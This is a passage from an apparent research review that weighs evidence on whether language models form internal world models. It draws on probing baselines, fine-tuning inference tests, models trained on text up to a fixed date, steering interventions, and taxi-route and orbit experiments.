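For example, if the floor is GloVe's score of 0.50 on coordinates, the ceiling is 1 and the probe on Llama-2 7B scores 0.88, the share is $(0.88 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.76$, so the probe recovers 76% of what the word vectors leave unexplained. With the article vectors as the floor, the share drops to about 50%, because they score 0.79 and Llama-2 averages just under 0.90 on the same places. Because the result depends so heavily on the floor, Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at any probe scores.

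The ceiling can matter just as much. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect, and probed them for a measure of the studies' combined precision. On a noisier kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, rather than because the model's representation had broken down. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it.

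Researchers can compute the ceiling exactly in an artificial task like this one, but not for the positions of real places, because predicting a position from a name takes knowledge that the probe's labels can't supply. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make a positive share smaller. The estimated floors are probably too low, because a better method might predict more from the same simple inputs, and low floors make the shares too large. Garg therefore treats the results for language models as approximate.

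### What spelling gives away

For Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, Garg's simple input was the spelling of each name, represented as counts of every sequence of two to four characters. Garg tried several regression methods on these counts, chose the one that did best on a validation set, and used its test score as the floor. This floor uses no language model and no text other than the names. The table shows how much of the remaining variance the published probes explain.

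| Dataset | R² from spelling alone | Share of the rest recovered, Llama-2 7B | Share of the rest recovered, Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films, books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

For places in the world and the US, spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the raw score, and the probes recover 63% to 77% of the rest. Some names contain part of the answer, such as "Iowa's Dallas County" in the US dataset.

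Spelling did slightly better on world places than the averaged word vectors, which scored 0.50 to 0.59. The comparison is rough because Garg also tried nonlinear methods and the word vectors don't cover every name. Letter sequences contain nothing about how people use a name in text, so a regression can learn only from its labels that names containing "ków", for example, tend to be in Poland. The French villages raised the same problem, with a country marker instead of spelling. Some of the word vectors' success may also come from this kind of learning, since many names share words such as "San". Neither Barenholtz nor Garg combined the two baselines, but a combined baseline would probably score higher than either alone.

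In New York City, the probes on the hidden states do no better than spelling. Garg estimates that a regression on spelling alone scores between 0.29 and 0.37 there, with 95% confidence. Llama-2 70B scores 0.36, within this range, and Llama-2 7B scores 0.22, below it. Names in this dataset often contain a borough or a number, which a regression on spelling can use. The larger model's better score might mean that it has a more detailed map of the city, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested, or only that it makes better use of such clues. The raw scores are therefore not evidence that Llama-2 has a map of New York, though it may still have one.

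Garg's method can also strengthen a claim. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, and then probed its hidden states for the state of the board. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 1. A prediction based on which player placed each disc, ignoring the flips, is right about a square's state 81% of the time. A linear probe on the hidden states is right 99% of the time and recovers 92% of the headroom, so the network must be tracking the flips. The evidence is weaker for published probes that read the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a chatbot's users from its hidden states. Those probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but a classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the probes'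 high scores are no evidence that the chatbot has a model of its user.

### Newer models and smaller areas

The largest model that Barenholtz tested was Llama-2 7B, from 2023, and Garg's scores for places come from the same family. Newer models might contain much more detail within countries. *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. When asked for coordinates, the best model, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, was off by 87 kilometers on average. France is over 900 kilometers from north to south, so information about the country alone could not produce errors that small.

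Recall could explain this accuracy, however, because the coordinates of all these towns are easy to find online. Decoupes and Guille also fitted probes to 100 of the towns and tested them on the other 900. Accuracy tended to improve with model size up to 32 billion parameters. The probes did much better when the prompt asked where the town was than when it gave only the name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that such questions made little difference. Decoupes and Guille did not use word vectors or spelling as a baseline, so it remains unclear how much of this local accuracy goes beyond what those could achieve.

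Written answers from other recent models are still much more accurate about countries than cities. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.1, coordinates and asked which city was there. The models usually got the country right, but even the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the correct city only 23% of the time. Wrong answers were often a famous city in the right country or region. This resembles the results of Barenholtz's probes, but the test is very strict. One of its sample answers is Canidelo, a suburb across the river from Porto, so a model that answered "Porto" would be wrong by only a few kilometers.

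Within cities, the evidence for newer models is even weaker. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave three open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London, asked them to describe each location, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings at the same spot. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than a listing picked at random from the same city, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly higher. But the scores measure similarity to the text of a real listing, which favors the random listing because it is written in the same style.

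Writing the coordinates as digits may also be an obstacle. After training on listings from part of each city, the models described the remaining areas better when they received each location as a continuous vector rather than digits. A model might therefore encode roughly where Venice Beach is when it reads the name, but fail to connect that information to a latitude and longitude in the prompt.

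## Whether models infer facts that no document states

A model that has memorized a city's coordinates will beat baselines that use spelling or word vectors, so beating them doesn't rule out recall. To separate inference from recall, researchers need facts that the training data implies but doesn't state. Some researchers add text that implies such facts to the training data, and others end the training data at a fixed date. Those who can't control the training data can at least check what the model has memorized.

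### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues gave random codes such as "City 50337" to five famous cities, including Paris and Lagos. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short exchanges, each giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a named city at least 2,000 kilometers away. No exchange stated which city a code stood for. Each distance included a random error of up to 200 kilometers, so that the model couldn't match it to an exact figure from its earlier training.

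When asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time. They could also use what they had learned. Given five dishes, four of them from neighboring countries, they assigned a 57% probability to the one from the hidden city's country. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The models must have combined many training examples, since a single distance fits every city on a ring.

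GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when it instead had up to 200 of these examples in its prompt and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The fine-tuning itself therefore probably linked the code to the city, and the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have recalled the distances and worked out the city when asked.

The method worked much less well for less famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. GPT-3.5 seems to have chosen a famous city that roughly fitted the distances, though the data probably contained enough information to identify the right one. The main experiment used 500 named cities per code. With errors of this size, 500 distances in different directions would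 fix a position to within 10 or 20 kilometers, and Ankara is about 350 kilometers from Istanbul.

In another task, each training example reported a single coin toss, and the models were asked whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two coins with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 tosses. All the models gave a higher probability to the answer "80%", but the gap was larger for those trained on 80% coins. Treutlein and colleagues could use the size of this gap to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore inferred information about the coin's bias that appeared in their probabilities but not in their top answers.

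Researchers call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. In another example, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that, when asked, models can sometimes describe a behavior they learned from fine-tuning.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B as it learned such tasks. Fine-tuning often had much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's hidden states. They suggest that the model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo, and that training only has to find a vector that moves the hidden states toward it. In their tests of the city task, fine-tuning a single middle layer produced some correct answers, but fine-tuning every layer produced almost none.

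If this explanation is right, the models used the clues to identify Paris, whose location, country and food were all stated in their original training data. A county's unpublished rate of overdue mortgages is different, because the model has no stored figure to retrieve. A similar mechanism could still produce an estimate. Reports of plant closures and falling house prices might lead the model to associate the county with a general concept of a struggling place, learned from other counties.

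### A hidden variable in ordinary text

Fine-tuning adds a narrow set of examples to a model that has already learned a great deal. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead built a hidden variable into the whole training corpus of a new model. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short, natural-looking documents with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, adding one of eight fixed vectors to its hidden states at each token. This made some words slightly more likely. The vectors formed a ring, and from one token to the next, the active vector stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on only these documents, which never mention the vectors or the ring.

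Knowing how the text was made, Jerpelea could calculate how likely each vector was to be active, given the text so far. The correct Bayesian estimate for vector $j$ at token $t$ is

$$b_t(j) \propto P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of switching from vector $i$ to vector $j$, and $P_j$ is the probability that Gemma gives the token $x_t$ when vector $j$ is active. Suppose a perfect reader is 90% sure that vector 3 is active and gives vectors 2 and 4 a 5% chance each. Allowing for a possible switch lowers vector 3 to 86% and raises the other two to 7% each. If the next token is three times as likely under vector 4 as under any other, vector 4 rises to 18%.

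A ridge regression predicted these probabilities from the new model's hidden states with an $R^2$ of 0.49 at the best layer. The regression ranked the active vector highest 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the exact calculation. The exact calculation had an advantage because it used Gemma's own probabilities, which the new model never received.

However, a control model did almost as well on the same documents. Its training text used the same eight vectors, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven. Its $R^2$ was 0.41, and it identified the active vector 52% of the time. Most of the readout's success therefore came from recognizing the words that each vector favors, and knowing the order of the ring added only about 0.08. On Garg's scale, which here runs from the control's score to that of the exact calculation, the original model got about a quarter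 of the way. Its lead over the control disappeared before the first switch in each document, where knowing the order can't help.

Jerpelea also tested whether the model had arranged the eight vectors in a ring. The average hidden states for each vector did form a ring, but this could have been an artifact, because the hidden state just after a switch may still reflect the previous vector, which is always a neighbor. When Jerpelea kept only the tokens before the first switch, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation. However, a circle in the true order still explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order ranked near the middle.

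No document states this order, so the model can't have recalled it, but it could have learned it from word statistics. Words favored by neighboring vectors occur near each other more often than words favored by distant ones, and Karkada and colleagues derive a circle from this kind of symmetry. Estimating the active vector also differs from estimating a county's mortgage arrears, because the evidence for the active vector is in the text the model is reading. For a county name alone, all the evidence would have to come from training. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the evidence was also in the text being read. The paper found approximate Bayesian estimates of a hidden cause in models trained on scrambled sequences of tokens.

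### Compounds that chemists had yet to test

Another way to rule out recall is to train a model only on text written before anyone discovered the fact. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained word2vec on abstracts about inorganic materials. They ranked chemical compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. They counted a compound as a prediction if it ranked high but had never appeared in an abstract with this word or a related one.

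To test these predictions, they trained separate vectors on the abstracts available before each year from 2001 to 2018, and took the top 50 from each set. On average, the predicted compounds were eight times as likely as random compounds from the same abstracts to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. One of the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 was CuGaTe₂, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012. By 2019 it was among the best thermoelectrics known. Two others of the five had also received attention by then, but nobody had yet studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

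The abstracts contained indirect evidence for such predictions. For example, the vector for CsAgGa₂Se₄ was close to those for "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides (compounds of elements such as sulfur and selenium), and most have a band gap, a property that distinguishes semiconductors from metals. These associations could connect the compound to thermoelectricity without any abstract mentioning both.

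Random compounds are an easy baseline, however. The predicted compounds were only three times as likely to be studied as random compounds with a band gap. A chemist who listed close relatives of known thermoelectrics might have done as well. The test also measures what researchers chose to study, and they may have been following the same associations in the literature.

A comparison with physics calculations partly answers this last objection. Among 7,663 compounds that had never appeared with thermoelectric terms, the ten that the word vectors ranked highest had an average calculated power factor (a measure of electrical performance) of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The word vectors' ranking of 83 materials also matched laboratory results better than the calculations did, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.31. This second result is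 weaker evidence because the abstracts may have reported some of those experiments.

Word2vec produces static embeddings and treats a compound's formula as an arbitrary string, so inferring implied facts doesn't require a large model, or even one that processes context. Such inference in a language model would be evidence that the model does more than recall text, but it would not show that the model goes beyond word statistics.

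The choice of training text matters too. When Tshitoyan and colleagues trained on all of Wikipedia, about ten times as much text, the vectors were much worse at analogies from materials science. Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, warn that static vectors vary with their training text.

### Language models that stop at a date

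Researchers in finance have since trained language models only on text published before a cutoff date, to prevent lookahead bias. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) produced two small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, for every year from 1999 to 2024. Even the earliest ChronoBERT matched or beat BERT, a standard model from 2018, on tests of language understanding. *DatedGPT* introduced twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Their average scores on seven benchmarks ranged from 39.4 to 41.8, compared with 36.6 to 41.1 for ordinary open models of similar size. The 4-billion-parameter models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) perform almost as well as ordinary models such as Gemma-3-4B, but lag on several tasks.

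Leaving out later text therefore reduces general ability only slightly, at least for small models, but it does remove knowledge of later events. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the 1999 version of ChronoGPT correctly named the winner of the 1992 US presidential election but got all five elections after its cutoff wrong.

Models with much earlier cutoffs are less capable, because less text survives to train them on. Talkie-1930, for example, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for representing the past, it did best among the models scored by the probabilities they gave to candidate answers. But its conversational version, which had to write its answers, scored only 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 94.4 for Kimi K3 and 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both these early-cutoff models and modern ones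 predict text from after their cutoffs less well. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM, trained on text from before 1913, needs 30% more bits to encode later text than earlier text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase after its own cutoff is 42%.

Dated models can also show how much forecasting skill remains without recall. In the *DatedGPT* study, models rated headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When the headlines appeared after the model's cutoff, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. For the latest version, whose training text covered most of the period, the figure was 0.330. The dated versions kept 86% of the apparent skill, and the model from Kelly and colleagues kept 91%.

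The study also reports a much larger lookahead effect, 0.264 points, from a regression that includes both versions' ratings. But the positive coefficient shows only that the later version's rating adds information to the earlier one's. A second rating of the same headline would probably add information even if neither model had memorized the outcome.

Written ratings from every version of ChronoGPT tested predicted returns poorly. But when He and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the model's hidden states, the portfolios performed about as well as those based on Llama 3.1. This resembles the county results, where probes did better than text outputs, and here the model can't have memorized the returns. The ratings and the regression are only loosely comparable, though, because the studies used different news sources and the regression also learned from past returns. Because the headline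 was in the prompt, the result shows that hidden states computed from news can help predict returns without recall, but not that the hidden state for a company's name contains facts that no document stated.

### Asking for the outcome without the news

Researchers who use ordinary models can't remove outcomes from the training data, but they can ask the models about those outcomes separately. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a headline from July 28, 2020, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". Kodak's shares closed 318% higher the next day. If a model rates the headline as good news, the rating may come from reasoning about the loan or from training data that reported the jump in the share price.

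They therefore also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's shares rose or fell on July 29, without giving it the headline. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and it answered "up". Their recall score is the total probability that the model gives to the two definite answers:

$$L = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

A score near 1 means that the model is confident it remembers the outcome, whether or not it is right, and a score near 0 means that it answers "unknown". They then tested whether the model's ratings of 91,357 headlines predicted returns better when $L$ was high:

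$$r = \varphi s + \eta L + \delta\,(s \times L) + \text{controls}$$

Here $r$ is the next day's return in percent, and $s$ is the rating, from −1 for bad to 1 for good. The estimates were 0.141 for $\varphi$ and 0.162 for $\delta$. When the model had no recall, a rating one step higher was associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher. When recall was certain, the difference was 0.303 points.

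The rating's effect was 0.21 points when the regression left out the recall score, so setting $L$ to zero removes about a third of the apparent skill. Gao and colleagues instead report that an increase of one standard deviation in $L$ adds 32% to the rating's effect.

They found a smaller boost, 12%, when the model used transcripts of earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending. On their estimates, recall would account for at most about 5% of the rating's effect, not 12%, because the model seldom claimed to remember capital spending and $L$ averaged no more than about 0.05 in any year.

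In 2024, after the model's cutoff, $L$ was practically zero for every company and day, but the ratings still predicted returns, with an effect of 0.436 points. Recall can't explain this result, though one year of data is too little to show that the model had become better at forecasting.

The recall score has two weaknesses. The model may answer "unknown" and still be influenced by a stored outcome, since prompt wording strongly affects what a model recalls. The score may also be high on days with heavy press coverage, when a headline might predict returns better anyway. But the model's remembered direction, $P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$, predicted actual returns when $L$ was above the median and not when it was below, so the model evidently did remember some outcomes.

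Other ways of detecting recall look less reliable. An earlier version of the study by Gao and colleagues used a score for the model's familiarity with the headline itself. In *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues tested whether five scores of this general kind could identify which of seven models had a given date in their training data. The results were close to chance once the researchers corrected for the models' scores being on different scales. Without that correction, the differences in scale made the scores seem very accurate in some cases.

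### The missing test for counties and firms

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on hidden states for the names of counties or companies. Buckmann and colleagues estimated county figures with a probe fitted only to state-level data, but the county figures were public, so the model could have memorized them.

One option is to use figures published after the cutoff. Because a county's ranking changes slowly, the probe should predict the part of the new figure that the last published one does not:

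$$u = y_{\text{new}} - (a + b\,y_{\text{old}})$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from a regression of new figures on old ones. A memorized copy of $y_{\text{old}}$ would then be no help. The test would be demanding, since much of $u$ may depend on events after the cutoff, which nothing in the training data could reveal.

Models with different training cutoffs allow another version of this test. If a government first published a statistic in 2018, researchers could fit the same probe to all twelve DatedGPT models and compare those with cutoffs before and after publication. If the probe works only on the later models, it is probably recovering memorized figures. If it works equally well on the earlier ones, their training data must have contained other evidence. The models are small, but that may not prevent the test from working, since Buckmann and colleagues' probes also beat the text output of a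 Llama model with only 1 billion parameters.

Researchers could also invent counties and write news reports about plant closures and house prices in each one, without ever mentioning mortgages. They would then train a model on the reports and probe its hidden states for each county's rate of overdue mortgages. As in Jerpelea's experiment, they could calculate how much the text implies about that rate and use that as the ceiling. But invented reports might be tidier than real news, and a model may process new places differently from those in its earlier training data. In Park's experiment, the model often failed to connect invented cities with its existing map.

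Confidential data would allow a test on real entities, as Buckmann and colleagues suggest. The profit margins of private companies that publish no accounts would be a better choice than a bank's own records of overdue mortgages, which probably follow the published county rates closely. The probe would still have to beat a regression on everything public about the same companies, such as their industry, location and number of employees, because otherwise it could be relying on memorized public facts.

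## Whether models use what a probe can read

Even if a hidden state contains a fact that no document states, the model may not use it. A probe finds any pattern that predicts a property, whether or not later layers respond to it. Suppose two of the numbers in a hidden state both rise with a city's latitude, and the model uses only one of them to answer questions about climate. A probe could read latitude from either, and its score wouldn't show which one the model uses.

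### How an intervention works

To find out, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. If a probe predicts latitude as $w^{\top}h + b$, they can replace the hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

This raises the probe's reading by $\alpha$ degrees. If the later layers use latitude in the form the probe reads, the answer should change as it would for a city $\alpha$ degrees farther north. If the answer stays the same, either the model does not use this direction or earlier layers have already passed the information on to other tokens.

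A changed answer after a push along a probe's direction does not show that the model uses what the probe reads, because a large push in any direction can disrupt a model. Researchers therefore also try pushes of the same size in random directions. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), hidden states for different kinds of reasoning were clearly separate, but pushing along the line between them had no more effect than pushing in random directions (p = 0.286). The strength of the push can also mislead. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models, larger models appeared easier to steer, but this was a result of the choice of units and strength. Probes for latitude and longitude worked in all 17 models, but the audit did not test whether the models use that information.

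### Moving cities and objects

In *More than Correlation*, an early test on places, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". At layer 12, they altered the name's hidden state in 80 steps so that a probe's reading moved closer to the city's true position. The model's accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points. When they moved the reading away instead, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to almost zero.

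Chen and colleagues interpreted the fall as evidence that the model uses its representation of space. But the two changes may have differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step shrinks or grows the error by a fixed proportion. If that proportion were 5%, 80 steps would reduce an error of 10 degrees to 0.2 degrees in one direction and increase it to almost 500 degrees in the other, far outside the range of coordinates on Earth. A change that large might disrupt the model whatever its direction. Random noise had no effect, but they tested it only in a related experiment, where a classifier they had trained on the last layer named the country.

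The tiny gain is more informative. GPT-Neo had named the wrong country for about half of the cities, and giving it the true coordinates produced a net correction of fewer than one in 250 of these errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing close to its best. It seems more likely that GPT-Neo mostly uses something other than the coordinates the probe reads to name countries, or that it has already taken in the information it needs by layer 12.

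The classifier experiment also moved Tokyo's hidden state toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. This result is expected whether the model uses a map or word statistics, since the same change could make the hidden state more like those of names that appear in South American contexts.

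Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects with objects. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and identified directions in its hidden states for six spatial relations. They then added one of these directions at the last token before the model answered where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 cases.

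| Direction added | Matching answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

They report no comparison with random directions, but adding random directions would be unlikely to produce the word "above" 100 times out of 100. The more serious problem is that the direction may represent the word "above" rather than the position. They derived it from sentences containing "above", added it just before the answer, and counted the answer as correct if it contained the right word. A better test would move the cup above the table and then ask where the table is. A model that uses positions should answer "below".

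The failure with "behind" is consistent with a weakness in the geometry. In a space of positions, opposite relations should point in opposite directions. Left and right nearly did in layer 24, with a cosine of 0.96 between one direction and the reverse of the other. For in front and behind, the cosine was only 0.11. It rose to 0.995 when Tehenan and colleagues kept just the main components of the six directions, so the neat three-dimensional space in their results comes partly from discarding the other components.

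### Reversing one input

Ordinary probing can't separate a property from the words that go with it. For example, to get a hidden state for a place farther south, a researcher has to use a different place name, which brings its own associations. *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (Buehler, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing prompts that differ only in the direction of one physical input.

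For example, a prompt might give the law that a metal gets stronger as its grains get smaller, and then say either that the grains grow or that they shrink. Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes whatever the two prompts have in common, including the vocabulary of metals. In simplified form, the difference for law $k$ is

$$h_k(\text{input up}) - h_k(\text{input down}) \approx u + s_k v$$

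where $u$ is the effect of the changed word itself and $v$ is the effect of its physical consequence. The sign $s_k$ is +1 if the output rises with the input, −1 if it falls and 0 if the law is neutral. If the model tracked only words, $v$ would be zero and the hidden state would move in the same way for every law. If it works out the consequence, the movement should depend on the law.

Buehler tested 60 laws on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. The hidden states moved the correct way for 39 of the 40 laws that have a direction, while controls based on wording alone were near chance. Intervening on the hidden states shifted the answer probabilities toward or away from the physically correct answer in all 12 matched cases. The effect of hidden states taken from a prompt with the opposite outcome also transferred to other mechanisms and answer formats. The transfer between formats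 is an advantage over the test with cups and tables, because a direction that stood only for a word such as "increase" shouldn't work when the answer takes another form.

In the same study, hidden states for a separate set of 72 prompts clustered by physical mechanism, but comparing the numbers in the prompts explained the clusters equally well. The static arrangement alone therefore doesn't show that the model sorted the problems by their physics.

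However, the prompts supplied the laws. The results show that the model derives and uses a consequence of its prompt, which is more than word association, but they don't show that it learned materials science in training. A similar experiment about places could omit the law. The climate generally gets colder as one travels north from Lyon and warmer as one travels north from Sydney, so changing "north" to "south" should move the two cities' hidden states in opposite ways. The model would have to supply each city's hemisphere itself, though it could infer that from the country alone.

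### Representations that models leave unused

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if it can be read but does not. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid or a line and gave four open models long sequences of neighboring words. On a grid, the sequence was a random walk. As a sequence went on, the words' hidden states came to reflect the layout.

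The models reliably continued the sequence with a valid neighbor when it was at the start of their own reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens and an instruction separated it from the answer. The layout was at least as clear in the hidden states in the second case, so the models had the information but failed to use it.

In another task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The open models' best results were about 40%, on the smallest grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule does not fully explain their low scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, did better on lines but also failed on grids. Both Gemini models that Lepori and colleagues tested solved the task almost perfectly when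 given the coordinates.

These layouts existed only in the prompt. The position of Paris, by contrast, could have helped a model predict text throughout training, so later layers had many chances to learn to use it. The experiment shows that a model can fail to use a readable layout, but not how often this happens with facts learned in training.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Researchers can also test whether a model behaves as if it had a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models' next turns were legal almost 100% of the time, and the current intersection appeared readable from their hidden states.

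Legal moves can be a weak test, as a variant of Connect-4 shows. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If $L^W(q)$ is the set of routes that the real streets allow from intersection $q$, and $L^m(s)$ is the set that the model accepts after a route $s$, a model with a perfect map satisfies

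$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every route } s \text{ that ends at } q$$

Vafa and colleagues' compression test takes two routes to the same intersection and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes routes to different intersections and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that only one intersection allows. The models did poorly. Street maps reconstructed from their routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets, and the models' navigation failed when the researchers forced detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

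*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that such errors can come from poor long-range planning as well as from an incoherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the most accurate of the taxi models, which had trained on random walks through the streets. They averaged its hidden states at each intersection to get a direction for that intersection. To "teleport" the taxi, they subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the destination, but required a different move. In 200 such cases, the model chose the right move for the new intersection 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time with the directions of random intersections and never without an edit.

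The model's map was also consistent from one move to the next. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction and then gave the model a legal move, the correct next intersection's direction grew most for 77% of streets. A list of separate facts about each intersection would be unlikely to produce this result. The model's errors came mostly from failing to track its position, because it represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its hidden state, where they interfere with one another. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, and the correct shared intersection was readable after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Strengthening the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the share of detour rides that reached their destination from 63% to 72%.

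The earlier conclusion still looks right for models trained on more efficient routes.

| Training routes | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where teleporting usually works | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with variations | 17.1% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 63.1% |

In the random-walk model, a linear probe identified the current intersection 98% of the time, almost as often as the averaged directions did, but teleporting with the probe's directions worked at most 59% of the time. A probe can therefore find a direction that predicts a property well but isn't the one the model mainly uses.

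A probe could also read latitude and longitude, with an $R^2$ of 0.988, although an untrained network scored 0.534. Beckmann and colleagues showed that the model uses the network of streets and a kind of compass that tracks the direction of the destination, but they did not show that it uses these coordinates. The model has a map, but it may differ from the one a coordinate probe would suggest. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) studied models trained on small grids. Coordinates were clearly readable in one model, while another grouped locations by which moves were possible from them.

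### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model uses from its earlier training when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the next positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and planet and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that had based its predictions on these quantities should learn the force from a few examples.

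The model's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted them and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that had the true masses and positions.

The fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test orbit, which are enough to reveal the effect of the masses. Without them, the test could have been unfair, because a planet is so light that its mass barely affects its orbit, and no model could infer that mass from positions alone. Pairs of bodies with similar masses also led to a nonsensical formula.

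*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, contrasts Kepler's geometric descriptions of orbits with Newton's account of why planets follow them. By that standard, the transformer at best learned a description like Kepler's. It did not need force to predict positions, just as a language model may not need coordinates to name a city's country.

Networks trained on Othello moves gave a similar result. Linear probes can read the board from these networks, but the networks made little use of the board when learning new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, however, so these experiments show what a model learns easily without showing everything it uses in its original task.

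### A map or a set of associations

An intervention that passes its controls shows that the model uses something along the direction the researcher changed, but this may be a set of associations rather than a map. If a hidden state links a city to Spanish, the Andes and the peso, pushing the state farther in that direction will make the answer "Argentina" more likely, even if the model has no representation of where Argentina is.

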